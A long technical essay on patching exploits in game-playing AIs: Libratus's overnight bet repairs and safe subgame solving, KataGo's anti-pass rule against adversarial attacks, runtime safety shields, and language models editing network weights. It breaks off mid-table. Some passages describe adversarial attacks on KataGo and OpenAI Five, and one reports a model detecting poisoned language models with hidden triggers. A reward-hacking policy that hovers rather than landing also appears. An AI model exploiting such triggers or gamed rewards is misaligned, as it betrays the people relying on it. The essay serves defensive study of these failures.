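The match was in heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with hidden cards, four rounds of betting, and bets of any size up to all of a player's chips. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built Libratus, describe the match in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. Over 120,000 hands, Libratus won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a forced bet at the start of a hand) and beat each of the four players individually. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives the final lead as $1,766,250 in chips, or about $14.70 a hand.

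Libratus's main strategy was a table of moves, called the blueprint, rather than a neural network. The program computed this table in advance by playing against itself. The full game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so Brown and Sandholm first simplified it by keeping only some of the possible bet sizes and grouping similar hands together in the last two rounds. The program then played simulated hands and tracked its regret for each action, which is how much more that action would have earned than its average choice. It gradually shifted towards the actions with the most regret.

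Libratus's strategy listed only some bet sizes, so in the first two rounds it usually rounded an unlisted bet to a nearby listed one. Treating $101 as $100 does little harm, but a bet of $150 may need a very different response from a bet of either $100 or $200. An opponent who found a size that Libratus rounded badly could keep using it.

Libratus repaired these gaps in five steps:

1. During the day, it recorded the sizes of its opponents' bets in the first round, combining all four players.
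2. It ranked the sizes by how often the players used them and how far they were from the nearest listed size.
3. It picked the top three. Brown and Sandholm chose this number because the computers could usually solve about three gaps to reasonable accuracy in 24 hours.
4. Overnight, it added each bet to the simplified game and computed a strategy for the play that follows it.
5. In the morning, it added the new strategies to the blueprint, leaving out any whose computation had not settled down.

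Brown and Sandholm write in *Libratus*, a shorter description of the program, that from then on Libratus used the new strategy whenever an opponent made that bet or one close to it.

If the new bet were the only one available in step 4, the opponent in the computation would have to make it with every hand. Libratus therefore normally included a standard bet size as an alternative. It sometimes left the alternative out, which is riskier, but then used the result only against an opponent who bet the new size most of the time.

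Libratus fixed the gaps that the professionals found by computing answers meant to work against anybody who made the same bet. It did not try to exploit the professionals' habits. Sandholm points out in *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* that programs which adapt to exploit one opponent tend to become exploitable themselves.

The ranking did not account for how much money a gap cost, so Libratus could repair the gap for a common but harmless bet instead of a rarer, more expensive one. Players who knew the method could have wasted the nightly repairs by making odd bets that gained them nothing. With three repairs a night, Libratus could fill fewer than 60 gaps during the match.

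It is unclear how much the repairs contributed to the win. Brown and Sandholm tested other parts of Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, their earlier champion program, but those tests did not separately measure the effect of the nightly repairs. According to the university's account, the professionals began to play more aggressively early in the hand, probably to avoid the later rounds, where Libratus was strongest. Libratus still rounded bets in the early rounds, so the repairs at least targeted the right part of the game.

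### Replacing part of a strategy safely

In the last two betting rounds, Libratus worked out its strategy during the hand. It solved the rest of the hand, called a subgame, in more detail than its precomputed blueprint had. When the opponent bet again, it solved a new subgame that included the exact bet size. Against Baby Tartanian8, the blueprint alone lost by 8 ± 15 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while the version with subgame solving won by 63 ± 28.

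The overnight repairs used a similar calculation. The problem in both is that the best play in one part of a poker game depends on what the opponent could have gained elsewhere. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates this with a coin game.

Only the opponent sees how a coin lands. The opponent can sell the coin, which earns $0.50 for heads and loses $0.50 for tails, or play on and let the program guess. The opponent loses $1 if the guess is correct and wins $1 if it is wrong. The program can also forfeit, which pays the opponent $1 and is never a good idea. With best play on both sides, the opponent averages zero.

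Suppose the program's blueprint guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and otherwise forfeits. The blueprint also expects the opponent to play on with three-quarters of heads coins and half of tails coins. In that case, 60% of the coins the program has to guess are heads, so it seems best to guess heads every time. But an opponent who notices this can sell every heads coin and play on only with tails:

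| Program's guesses (heads / tails / forfeit) | Opponent's gain from playing on with heads | Opponent's gain from playing on with tails | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint: 50 / 25 / 25 | 0 | +$0.50 | $0.50 |
| Always heads: 100 / 0 / 0 | −$1.00 | +$1.00 | $0.75 |
| Cautious repair: 62.5 / 37.5 / 0 | −$0.25 | +$0.25 | $0.375 |
| Best strategy: 25 / 75 / 0 | +$0.50 | −$0.50 | 0 |

The last column shows the value of the opponent's better option, averaged over the two sides of the coin. Always guessing heads would be right if the opponent never changed its strategy, but it makes the program more exploitable than before. Brown and Sandholm call this kind of calculation, which assumes the opponent's strategy is fixed, unsafe subgame solving.

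Safe subgame solving adds a condition. For every hand h that the opponent might hold at the start of the subgame,

new(h) ≤ old(h)

where old(h) is the most the opponent could win from there against the blueprint, and new(h) is the most the opponent could win against the replacement. If this holds for every hand, no opponent can gain from the change, so exploitability cannot rise. To enforce it, the solver gives the opponent an imaginary extra option, which is to take old(h) and leave. The program then looks for a strategy that gives the opponent no reason to prefer entering the subgame.

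In the coin game, old(h) is 0 for heads and $0.50 for tails. Always guessing heads breaks the condition, because the opponent's gain with tails rises to $1. The cautious repair satisfies the condition, but the best strategy does not, because it raises the opponent's gain with heads from 0 to $0.50.

That increase is harmless, since an opponent with heads could already have made $0.50 by selling. Brown and Sandholm therefore relax the condition by the amount the opponent gave up to reach the subgame. If several subgames follow from the same mistake, they must share this allowance. In poker, the relaxation lets the program guard less against hands such as a two and a seven, which a sensible opponent would have folded much earlier.

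Libratus relaxed the condition further by using estimates of what the opponent could win, because strict limits tended to make its play too cautious. If no estimate is off by more than Δ, exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest level achievable by changing those subgames, but this doesn't guarantee an improvement on the blueprint. Libratus also used unsafe solving when it first reached the third round of each hand. Sandholm's remark after the match that late changes could only improve the strategy was therefore a little too strong.

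Brown and Sandholm measured the exploitability of each approach in two simplified poker games, in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| Method | Two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 41.4 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe solving | 396.8 | 79.3 |
| Safe solving with strict limits | 18.8 | 233.5 |
| Safe solving with estimates | 9.8 | 72.6 |

Unsafe solving did well in one game but made the program almost ten times as exploitable in the other. The estimates worked better than the strict limits in both games, although their guarantee is weaker.

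Another of their experiments comes closer to the gaps that the professionals found. The program's simplified game lacked one of the three bet sizes that the opponent could use. Rounding the missing bet left the program exploitable by 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Solving a new subgame after each such bet reduced this to 119.

### Why this is harder in Go and Dota

Libratus could easily locate a gap in its blueprint by comparing each bet with the blueprint's list of bets. KataGo has no such list. It already produces an estimate for every legal move in a ring position, but the estimates are wrong.

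Poker hands are also short. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) explains that Libratus always solved its subgames to the end of the hand, where the winner is known. This took too much computation in the early rounds, so Libratus needed its blueprint there. In the middle of a fight involving a ring-shaped group, a Go program usually can't search to the end of the game and has to rely on its value network.

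Exploits in Dota are even harder to correct this way. The split-pushing strategy that beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row spanned a whole game, so a full response could not feasibly be computed overnight. Even for the early magic wand purchase, the Dota exploit most like a missing bet, OpenAI had to train the bot further.

### The rule against early passing

A hand-written rule can work in Go if the mistake is simple enough. *Pass attack*, a page on the website for the research on KataGo's exploits, describes such a mistake. The attacker takes a corner and leaves weak stones scattered around the rest of the board. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones and win, but when it plays without search, it passes before doing so. The attacker then passes too, which ends the game. Under the computer rules that KataGo trained on, the attacker's stones stop KataGo from scoring the territory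 around them, so the attacker wins with its corner.

To prevent this, Wang and colleagues wrote a rule that forbids KataGo to pass until its only legal moves are in its own pass-alive territory. A group is pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it even if its owner passed on every turn, and KataGo can check this exactly with Benson's 1976 algorithm. The rule also forbids KataGo to play inside that territory. Otherwise KataGo, unable to pass, might fill its own liberties until it lost the stones.

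The rule works because the mistake always involves the same action, and the program can test reliably whether that action is safe. Playing on usually does no harm either. The patched KataGo won 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one with 2,048 visits a move, about the same share as without search.

Passing is sometimes the right move in Go. In a seki, neither player can capture the other's stones, and whoever tries first loses their own. Wang and colleagues show a position in which KataGo should pass and would win by 8.5 points. The patched version has to play into the seki instead and loses by 25.5. One of their attackers learned to exploit this weakness, which the rule had created, by setting up such positions consistently. The same attacker lost to the unpatched KataGo.

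The patch made little difference to KataGo's normal play, because even a small amount of search stops the pass attack. At 8 visits, the attacker won 88% of its games when it simulated KataGo's search exactly, and 15% when it used its usual prediction, which takes less compute. The researchers wrote the rule mainly to keep their attackers from getting stuck on the pass attack.

KataGo's developers later added their own rule about passing. According to KataGo's *Various bugfixes for search and training*, the search could usually correct the network's bad estimates, but sometimes it explored a pass followed by a pass in reply, which could delay or prevent the correction. In the notes, the developers call the fix "a crude hack" and give no test results. The fix is on by default when people play against KataGo or use it to analyse games.

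Nobody seems to have found a comparable rule for the cyclic attack. *Early adversarial training* notes that the researchers could patch the other exploit by hand, but that the cyclic attack is hard to defend against. A program can easily detect a ring of stones, but it also has to decide whether the ring is in danger and which move would save it. Both judgments depend on the liberties and eyes of several groups.

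Simple substitutes would probably cause new problems. If KataGo refused to form rings, it would give up many good moves, and an opponent could use the threat of a ring to force it into worse ones. If it always captured the group inside as soon as possible, it would waste moves whenever the ring was safe. Benson's algorithm wouldn't help much, because most groups are not pass-alive in the middle of the game, even when they are in no real danger.

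### How a shield works

The pass rule is in effect a small shield that people wrote by hand. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to build one automatically from a rule in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. For example, Lyu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *AUTOREPAIR*, write a rule for a car that follows another one:

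□[0,T] (d > 5)

Here d is the distance between the cars, and the box means that the condition must hold at every moment from 0 to T. The lowest value of d − 5 measures how well a drive satisfies the rule. If the smallest distance between the cars is 3, the score is −2.

The shield's only inputs are the situation and the proposed action, so developers can build it without understanding how the network works. They do need at least a rough model of which actions are unsafe and when. With such a model, they can sometimes use model checking, which examines every situation the model can reach, to prove that the shield enforces its rule.

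If a policy samples its actions from a probability distribution, the shield can set the probability of an unsafe action to zero, as *Follow the STARs* (2025) does. The same method can limit an action that is acceptable only a finite number of times by lowering its probability a little after each use until it reaches zero.

Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, use a more elaborate shield for machines such as cars. Before each action, it goes through up to three checks:

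1. It simulates the policy for the next T steps. If nothing unsafe happens, the policy's action goes ahead.
2. Otherwise, it looks for some other way to continue safely after the proposed action. If it finds one, the action still goes ahead.
3. If not, it looks for a safe sequence that begins with a different action, and uses that action.

If the third check also fails, the model predicts that an accident is unavoidable, but does so up to T steps in advance. The first check requires at least T runs of the network, and each of the others requires solving an optimisation problem.

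A shield can need much less computation than this. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) builds one from a simple linear formula that computes its own action. If the network's action differs from the formula's by more than a threshold, the shield uses the formula's action instead. In the paper's tests, these shields corrected every unsafe command.

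### When the shield and the policy disagree

A safe replacement isn't necessarily a good one. Luan and colleagues examined a fallback rule in Connect Four that replaced an illegal move with a legal one that missed an immediate win. Even a sensible replacement can leave the policy in a situation that it would never have reached on its own and plays badly.

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that agents trained with a shield did better than agents given one after training. Agents trained with the shield learned a good strategy within its limits, while the others could have already learned a strategy that conflicts with those limits. The same conflict could arise when a developer adds a shield to a finished program to stop an exploit.

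Repeated corrections can make behavior worse. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a car that swerves from side to side because its network keeps steering it out of its lane and its shield keeps steering it back. They also prove an upper bound on the extra cost of interventions. This bound can grow with the square of the task's length if the shield intervenes often. However, they scale the cost of each step to at most 1, so the actual total grows no faster than the length and the bound is loose.

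Their solution is to train the policy on the shield's corrections. The simplest version runs the policy and the shield together, records the actions the machine actually takes, and trains the policy to imitate them, repeating until the shield no longer intervenes. Unlike the repairs to Libratus and KataGo's code, this changes the policy's weights, but doesn't require the original training data.

With the simple version, the policy can also learn the shield's clumsy driving. Zhou and colleagues therefore adjust the recorded runs before training on them, aiming to satisfy the safety rule while staying as close as possible to what the original policy would have done.

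Both repairs were tested on a simulated car that has to climb a hill in as few steps as possible. The original policy took 83.8 steps on average but always reached the top at a higher speed than the safety rule allowed. The simple repair took 89.3 steps. The repair that stayed close to the original policy took 84.9, and the shield no longer had to intervene.

Lyu and colleagues take a similar approach. Their method finds the period in which the system broke a rule, searches for a small change to the controls that would have prevented the violation, such as braking earlier, and retrains the controller on the corrected run.

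*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) compares a shield with a method that repairs the system once for each new obstacle. In one test of 200 runs, the repaired system succeeded every time and took 95.7 seconds of computing in total, including the repair. The shield succeeded in 97% of runs and took 573.2 seconds because it had to deal with the same obstacles again in every run. The same reasoning favors a lasting repair for a game-playing program that will meet the same exploit many times.

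### What an opponent can still exploit

The methods differ in what developers need to know beforehand and in what they leave open to an opponent:

| Repair | What developers need beforehand | Cost per move | What an opponent can still exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus's nightly repairs | A list of covered bets and a way to solve what follows a new one | Almost none after the overnight computation | Gaps that Libratus has not filled, and errors in its estimates |
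| KataGo's pass rule | The faulty action and a test for when it is safe | Very little | Positions in which the rule forces a bad move |
| Shield | A precise rule and a model of what actions lead to | From one simple formula to a long simulation and two optimisation problems | Losses that the rule does not cover, and errors in the model |
| Shield with corrections fed back | The same, plus access to the weights | Little if developers can then remove the shield | The same, plus any faults that retraining introduces |

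Most research on shields concerns machines that face no opponent. Zhou and colleagues' shield, for example, needs to find only one safe sequence of actions. In a game, the opponent moves between those actions, so a shield would need a safe answer to every possible reply, and checking them all amounts to searching the game tree.

In Go, a developer could easily write a rule that KataGo must never lose a ring of more than 20 stones. To enforce it, the shield would have to recognise that a ring is in danger while KataGo could still save it. KataGo's search failed to do this in some positions even with a billion visits, so the shield would need a better way to judge rings than KataGo has.

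## Language models that edit a policy's weights

A language model can also change the network directly through weight-space programming, in which it reads the network's weights as numbers and writes new values for some or all of them, without gradient training. The term comes from *Sparks of weight-space programming*, a blog post that Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT published on 2 November 2026. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra name the games that small networks had learned to play, repair networks that failed, and write new networks from scratch. Other researchers published more than a dozen follow-up studies within weeks.

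Editing a policy's weights with a language model appeals to developers because it is fast. KataGo's developers needed months of training on ring positions to stop one attacker, whereas a language model can return an edited network in a single reply. But the game policies that language models have repaired so far are small, and their faults came from the experimenters or from training and had not been discovered by an opponent.

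### From a failed episode to a list of edits

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the MIT experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A repair in that study has three steps:

1. The prompt contains the game's source code without the drawing routines, a description of the network, all its weights to three decimals, and a record of one episode in which the policy fails. It asks for a diagnosis and a list of edits, and says that no tools are available and that the edit cannot be tested.
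2. The reply explains the fault and lists the edits. For example, the line "w2[3,17] = 1.25" sets the connection from unit 3 to unit 17 in the second layer of weights to 1.25. A script copies these values into the network and leaves the other weights alone.
3. The edited network plays 1,024 new episodes with different random starts. Kundu set the pass mark, 90% success, before the first attempt.

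The weights of the smaller network that Kundu tested took up about 25,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. Ten repair attempts cost $3.14 in total.

According to Kundu, the MIT group's own example was a simulated car that drove into a ramp and stalled. Its network had 171,664 weights. Astra changed about 6,000 of them (3.5%) in one reply, without tools. The car then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes.

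The MIT group's result is striking, but it is weak evidence of how often such a repair works, because the group tried most of its tasks one to four times and did not state its grading rules. Kundu therefore made five attempts at each repair and published every prompt, reply and score.

### The car and the lander

Kundu's first faulty policy plays MountainCar, in which a car starts in a valley and has to reach a flag on the hill to its right. Each push of the engine changes the car's speed by 0.001, while gravity can take away up to 0.0025, so the car has to swing back and forth to build enough momentum to climb.

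Ordinary training produced a policy that chose its actions almost at random, which left nothing to diagnose. Kundu therefore trained the policy further with a reward for any immediate progress to the right. The resulting policy pushed right at every step and never reached the flag.

The other policy plays LunarLander, in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. Kundu trained it with a reward that penalized landing as much as crashing but did not penalize hovering, and it learned to hover until time ran out. The prompts did not mention the reward used to train either policy.

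| Task | Success before | Success after each of the five edits | Weights changed in the best edit | Success of a hand-coded controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 0% | 100%, 99.9%, 99.9%, 99.9%, 99.9% | 1.5% | 100% |
| LunarLander | 0% | 85.6%, 84.9%, 72.7%, 67.7%, 85.0% | 19.2% | 80.3% |

All five car repairs passed, but four were nearly identical, so they are weaker evidence than five independent successes. None of the lander repairs reached the 90% mark. The best one landed in 94.9% of episodes, but sometimes outside the flags.

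Claude's diagnoses were correct but incomplete. In all five replies about the lander, Claude pointed out that the network held the craft's vertical speed at zero and barely responded to its altitude. Kundu's measurements confirmed this. The network's preference for firing the main engine changed by 27.7 for each unit of vertical speed and by only 2.0 for each unit of altitude. Claude did not guess in any reply that a badly chosen reward had caused the fault, and nothing in the prompt would have revealed it.

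### How tanh(1000v) steers the car

All five car repairs work the same way. Each turns one unit of the network into a detector for the car's direction of motion and makes the car push in that direction. This adds energy on every swing, as when a person on a playground swing gains height by pushing in time with the motion.

Each unit in this network adds up its weighted inputs and applies tanh, a function that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Tanh hardly changes inputs near zero, and it returns almost exactly 1 or −1 for inputs beyond about 3 in either direction. The car's velocity v always lies between −0.07 and 0.07. With a weight of 1, a velocity of 0.02 would therefore produce an output of about 0.02, which larger signals elsewhere in the network could easily outweigh.

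Claude set the weight to 1,000. The same velocity then gives tanh(20), which is practically 1, and a velocity of −0.02 gives practically −1. The unit has become a switch that reports the direction of motion and ignores the speed. A unit in the next layer multiplies this signal by 10 and applies tanh again, which sharpens the switch at very low speeds. The output layer then turns the result into a score for each action, and the car takes the action with the highest score:

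| Velocity | First unit | Second unit | Scores for left / no push / right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −k / 0 / +k | Right |
| 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.76 | −0.76k / 0 / +0.76k | Right |
| −0.001 | −0.76 | −1.00 | +k / 0 / −k | Left |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | Tie |

The constant k is large enough to outweigh whatever remains of the old network.

The last row caused the only failure. In the best repair, the old network breaks the tie and pushes right. In the other four, the car starts by moving left. Claude described this as a good opening, but it adds about 11 steps on average, and in one of the 1,024 episodes the car backed into the wall at the left edge and ran out of time. Claude could not run the network, and an engineer who had run it would probably have noticed this.

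### Grafts and repairs

Kundu calls these edits "grafted controllers". The repairs make the policy push in the direction of motion, a standard solution to MountainCar, without correcting anything it had learned. Four of the five disconnect all other units from the output. The fifth changes only about 68 of the network's 4,547 weights, but its new units outweigh the old ones by a margin of 100, so the old network affects the output only when the car is almost exactly at rest. The share of weights changed is therefore a poor measure of how much of a policy survives.

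The lander repairs go further and use almost nothing that the network learned in training. Claude instead rebuilt a hand-written landing program inside the network from memory. The program comes with Gymnasium, the library that supplies both tasks, and the prompt referred to it in only one line. Claude had to write a chain of if-then rules as tanh units without testing them, which is difficult, but the edited networks chose the same action as the original program in 86% to 90% of the situations they met. Three of the five landed between the flags more often than the program does.

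The MIT group's edit to the stalled car comes closer to a repair. According to Kundu, it added a separate path through a few units in each layer. This path switches off once the car has cleared the ramp, and the trained network drives the rest of the way. In *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models*, Coelho and Solowjow (2026) report similar edits to a robot's policy that add a corrective movement when the robot gets stuck.

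This type of edit resembles a shield stored in the network's weights. It has a similar limitation, since somebody has to know how to recognise the situation and what to do in it.

Language models differ in how much of the old policy they keep. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026) summarises a comparison by Lehmann, whose *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) covers the repair of trained game policies. In that comparison, Astra rebuilt the policy, while Claude Opus 5.5 made small edits to it.

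These habits do not seem to be fixed. In Kundu's experiment, Opus 5.5 replaced nearly everything. In Oksanen's own experiment, the models had to adapt a network of 253 weights, trained to steer one tractor, to another tractor with slower steering. Astra kept many of the weights, rescaled others and disconnected the inputs for the last four steering commands. Anthropic's Claude Fable set most of the weights to zero and wrote a simple controller of its own. Each model had only one session with this network, so the contrast could be chance.

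A developer who only wants the car to reach the flag can accept a graft, which replaces the policy's own judgement with a textbook rule. In a strong player such as KataGo, the same replacement would discard the judgement that makes it strong, and nobody has a textbook rule for fights around a ring of stones.

### A repair test with exact answers

Success rates over sampled episodes cannot always distinguish a correct policy from one that succeeded by chance. Crayton avoided this problem by using games small enough to solve exactly. The policy repeatedly plays a two-choice game against an opponent drawn from a known population, such as one that always cooperates or one that copies the policy's last move. An evaluator computes the best possible average score and checks whether a repaired network reaches it or only comes close.

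Crayton tested one mid-size open model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had to answer in a single reply without tools. In 62 of 66 replies, the model correctly recovered the complete set of rules a network followed. The evaluator checked these answers against every sequence of ten moves by the opponent.

Repair was much harder, and the model succeeded in only 4 of 18 attempts. It located the planted mistake in 5 replies but corrected it in only 2 of those. According to the paper's text, the model never repaired a network it had misdiagnosed, which fits these counts only if the other 2 successful replies gave no diagnosis. In two replies, the model changed the right pair of weights but chose values that made the network play worse.

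The wording of the prompt affected how many weights the model changed. The original prompt said that the network was "changed in one output", and the typical reply changed one weight, although undoing the fault required changing two. When Crayton instead described the fault as a wrong action in one state, the typical reply changed two weights, but the model repaired only 2 of 18 networks, compared with 4 under the original wording. This difference is too small to mean anything, so the misleading phrase does not explain the low success rate. Crayton thinks the hard part is choosing the values of the two weights.

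These results come from one model that is weaker than Astra or Opus 5.5, and a stronger model might do much better. The failure is still informative because the conditions were favorable. The networks were tiny, the fault was in one place, and the model could usually work out exactly what such a network did. Evidently, understanding a policy is not enough to know which weights to change.

A blind evolutionary search that started from the faulty networks did worse than the language model. It repaired none of the six networks after 1,000 evaluations and one after 10,000, and it changed every weight. The language model's edits were small, and it made them without any evaluations.

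### What language models read in the weights

Repairing a strong player would have to begin with a diagnosis, and it is unclear how much a language model can learn from a larger network's weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, a working note from the Alan Turing Institute, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave Astra and Opus 5.5 the MIT group's four game-playing networks. Both models named the game correctly in 12 of 12 attempts. Both fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights, so they were not just guessing from the network's shape.

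But most of what they read was in the first layer, whose weights show where on the board each kind of object appears. A person can see the same thing in a simple heatmap of these weights. The researchers then trained networks on three games they had invented. Astra recovered the layout of the board but mostly missed how the games worked, including what each action did, and it often named a familiar game whose rules did not match those of the invented one.

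Kundu found a similar tendency in Claude to fall back on familiar answers. In one test, four networks for simple control tasks had extra, unused inputs and outputs to disguise which task each had learned. In 47 of 56 attempts, Claude named the well-known task that matched the network's shape. In a second version of the test, it was right in all seven replies that mentioned unused inputs and wrong in the other 21. Ahmed's *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a model that could not run code, and describes the model's reading of the weights as "local arithmetic plus priors".

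Network size also matters. Oksanen cites a study by Liu and Yang in which Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse with networks of 3,457.

KataGo's trouble with rings of stones would be hard to find from the weights alone. Its signs appear far from the input layer, and Wang and colleagues found them by comparing the network's activations on pairs of positions. Someone looking only at the weights would not know which positions to compare.

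Another of the Turing Institute's tests is a closer analogy to an exploit. The researchers asked Astra to pick out small language models that someone had poisoned, meaning trained to misbehave when a certain trigger appears. A closed ring is a kind of trigger for KataGo, though nobody planted it. Astra picked out a model poisoned during its original training in 10 of 10 runs and one poisoned by later training in 7 of 10, but it never found the trigger or described the misbehaviour. Knowing only that something was wrong with KataGo would be of little help in repairing it.

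### Programs score higher than written weights

Goworek and colleagues also asked several models to write game-playing policies in two forms, as a Python program and as a list of weights. The games were Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, and two others in a miniature version of the Atari collection. Every model did better with programs, often by a wide margin:

| Model | Game | Score of its program | Score of its network |
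|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Breakout | 580 | About 31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Asterix | 301 | About 15 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | Breakout | 439 (average) | 19 to 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Breakout | 129 (average) | Below 5 (average) |

Astra's networks come closest to matching its own programs, keeping half to two-thirds of the programs' scores. Crayton found the same pattern on a smaller scale. The model's policy was optimal in 20 of 20 cases when it could describe the policy as states and rules, which a script then converted into weights, but in 13 of 20 when it had to write every weight itself.

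The networks that the models write are in effect programs too. Astra's Breakout network uses only 815 of its 20,486 weights, and most of its units act as on-off switches, like the velocity detector in Kundu's car. Two language models independently translated the network back into Python, and their programs chose the same move in all 49,189 game situations tested. The translations also showed that the network tracks the ball and moves the paddle but ignores the bricks.

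Because a language model wrote such a network, a developer can easily inspect and repair it by working on the equivalent program. Networks trained by reinforcement learning, by contrast, use nearly all of their weights and do not decompose into a few readable rules.

The models also did poorly when there was no obvious program to translate. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits were right 50% of the time. A simple method that compares each image with the average image of each digit gets 82%, and an ordinary trained network of the same size gets 97%. Judging a Go position is probably more like recognising digits than like following a ball.

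The MIT group's most widely repeated comparison is between Astra's Breakout network, which scored 517, and a network trained by reinforcement learning for 500 million steps, which scored 25. Goworek and colleagues think the trained network was probably a weak baseline, because a 2024 study reported 679 for a carefully tuned version of the same training method, though the two studies may have measured scores differently. The comparison therefore doesn't show that language models write better policies than training produces.

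### What trial runs add

A language model usually does better when it can test its edits. The clearest example is Acrobot, in which a two-part pendulum has to swing its tip above a line as quickly as possible. The score is roughly minus the number of steps, so numbers closer to zero are better. Kundu asked Claude to write a network for this task from nothing:

| How the network came about | Score |
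|---|---|
| Claude, no trial runs (median of three) | −283.4 |
| Claude, 5 batches of 32 trial episodes | −84.8 |
| Claude, 25 batches of 32 trial episodes | −83.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, 100,000 steps | −90.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, 5 million steps | −76.4 |

Without trial runs, Claude chose a rule that was physically sensible but slow. In one attempt, it used its entire output budget on reasoning and gave no answer. With five batches of trials, it came close to a fully trained policy, although Kundu ran each of the two versions with trials only once.

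Trials also helped with repairs. Without a simulator, Fable only occasionally fixed Oksanen's tractor network. With 25 simulated evaluations, Fable and Astra each produced a working controller, and both controllers later steered a real tractor without human intervention. Training the network by gradient descent gave higher accuracy but took far more simulation.

An edit chosen using trial runs may fit only those trials. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), Astra edited language models, with 50 requests to run the target model in each search. In one search, its best edit raised the score on practice math problems by 29.7 percentage points but lowered the score on new problems by 0.35 points. Astra discarded that edit, and kept the original weights in 6 of 16 searches.

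Results also varied between searches. Three searches for the same improvement in the same model raised its score on new problems by 29, 5 and 27 points. The most successful search changed the fewest weights, 1,023.

With enough trials, it becomes hard to tell whether the language model understood the fault or found the edit by trial and error. Ahmed's paper raises this concern about reported repairs. The difference matters to a developer once an opponent can respond, because an edit found by testing against one recorded attack could easily stop only that attack, as hand-written positions did in KataGo's training.

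### The distance to an exploit that players found

None of these studies has a language model repair an exploit that people discovered in a strong game-playing system. Crayton planted the faults directly, Kundu produced them by training with badly chosen rewards, and Oksanen's tractor network had been trained for a different machine. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) leaves the repair of policies trained by reinforcement learning to future work.

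The faults were also easy to observe, because a car that never reaches the flag fails in every episode and one recording shows the whole problem. But a recording of one game that KataGo lost to the cyclic attack would show only one of the many kinds of ring that Wu listed. The repaired car also has no opponent who can study the edit and look for a way around it.

A language model with access to a programming environment can work on a network too large to fit in a prompt, because it can load the weights and examine selected parts. At Kundu's rate of about 4.6 tokens per weight, for example, a network with ten million weights would take up 46 million tokens, far too many for a prompt. The MIT group used this approach on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with about 0.8 billion weights that tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and Qwen's score on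 a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

In Kundu's replication, Claude achieved a similar gain, from 6.7% to as much as 58.1%, by changing a different part of the network. About a third of that gain came from a change that made the model's choice of words more random. According to Oksanen, the MIT group believes the editing removed an obstacle to an ability the model already had, and could not add one it lacked. In both studies, edits did not improve a small model that seldom repeated itself.

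Whether a language model could repair KataGo may depend on what the network already contains. KataGo judges most surrounded groups correctly, so perhaps it has a sound judgement that a faulty signal overrides whenever a ring is closed. In that case, a small edit that weakens the signal might fix much of the problem. If Wu is right that the network's way of counting liberties cannot handle rings, there may be no correct judgement to recover, and an edit would have to supply one.

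A language model might not be able to tell whether a repair is impossible or only difficult. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested several models on 42 tasks that involve reading, repairing, writing and compressing networks. Some tasks asked for impossible edits, and even the best models could not distinguish these from difficult ones. A model working on KataGo could therefore use its whole budget on a repair that the network lacks the capacity for, or give up on one that was possible.

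Researchers could test this with existing material. A language model could use Wang and colleagues' paired positions, with and without a closed ring, to measure which parts of the network respond to the ring. It could then edit the channels in layer 26 where Wang and colleagues suggested intervening, and check the effect on rings it had not seen. The KataGo network from June 2022 would be a good subject because it had not yet trained on ring positions.

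## Language models that write code, rewards or training data

A language model can also change how a system plays without editing any weights. It can write the policy as a program, write the reward on which the policy retrains, or write examples from which the policy learns. All three routes rely on writing programs or text, which current models do much better than writing weights. They go wrong in different ways:

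| What the model writes | What it works from | What happens next | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The current program and records of its games | The new program plays | The model misreads why the old program lost |
| A reward | A description of the task and the results of trial training | Reinforcement learning retrains the policy | The policy collects the reward without winning |
| Training data | Failed games and a way to test corrections | The policy trains on the corrected examples | The examples are too narrow, or one error replaces another |

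### Policies written as programs

Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, had a language model improve Python programs that play three Atari games. The program for Pong, for example, has one function that predicts the path of the ball and another that moves the paddle. The researchers wrote a description of each function and some starting code. After that, every revision followed the same steps:

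1. The program plays a short stretch of the game, up to 400 steps in Pong, while software records what each function receives and returns.
2. The program also plays a much longer game, which produces a score.
3. The language model reads the code, the recording and a comment on the score, such as how many points the program still needs to win.
4. It rewrites the functions, and the new version plays the next game.

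The best programs did about as well as networks trained with DQN and PPO, two standard reinforcement-learning methods:

| Game | Program | DQN | PPO | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
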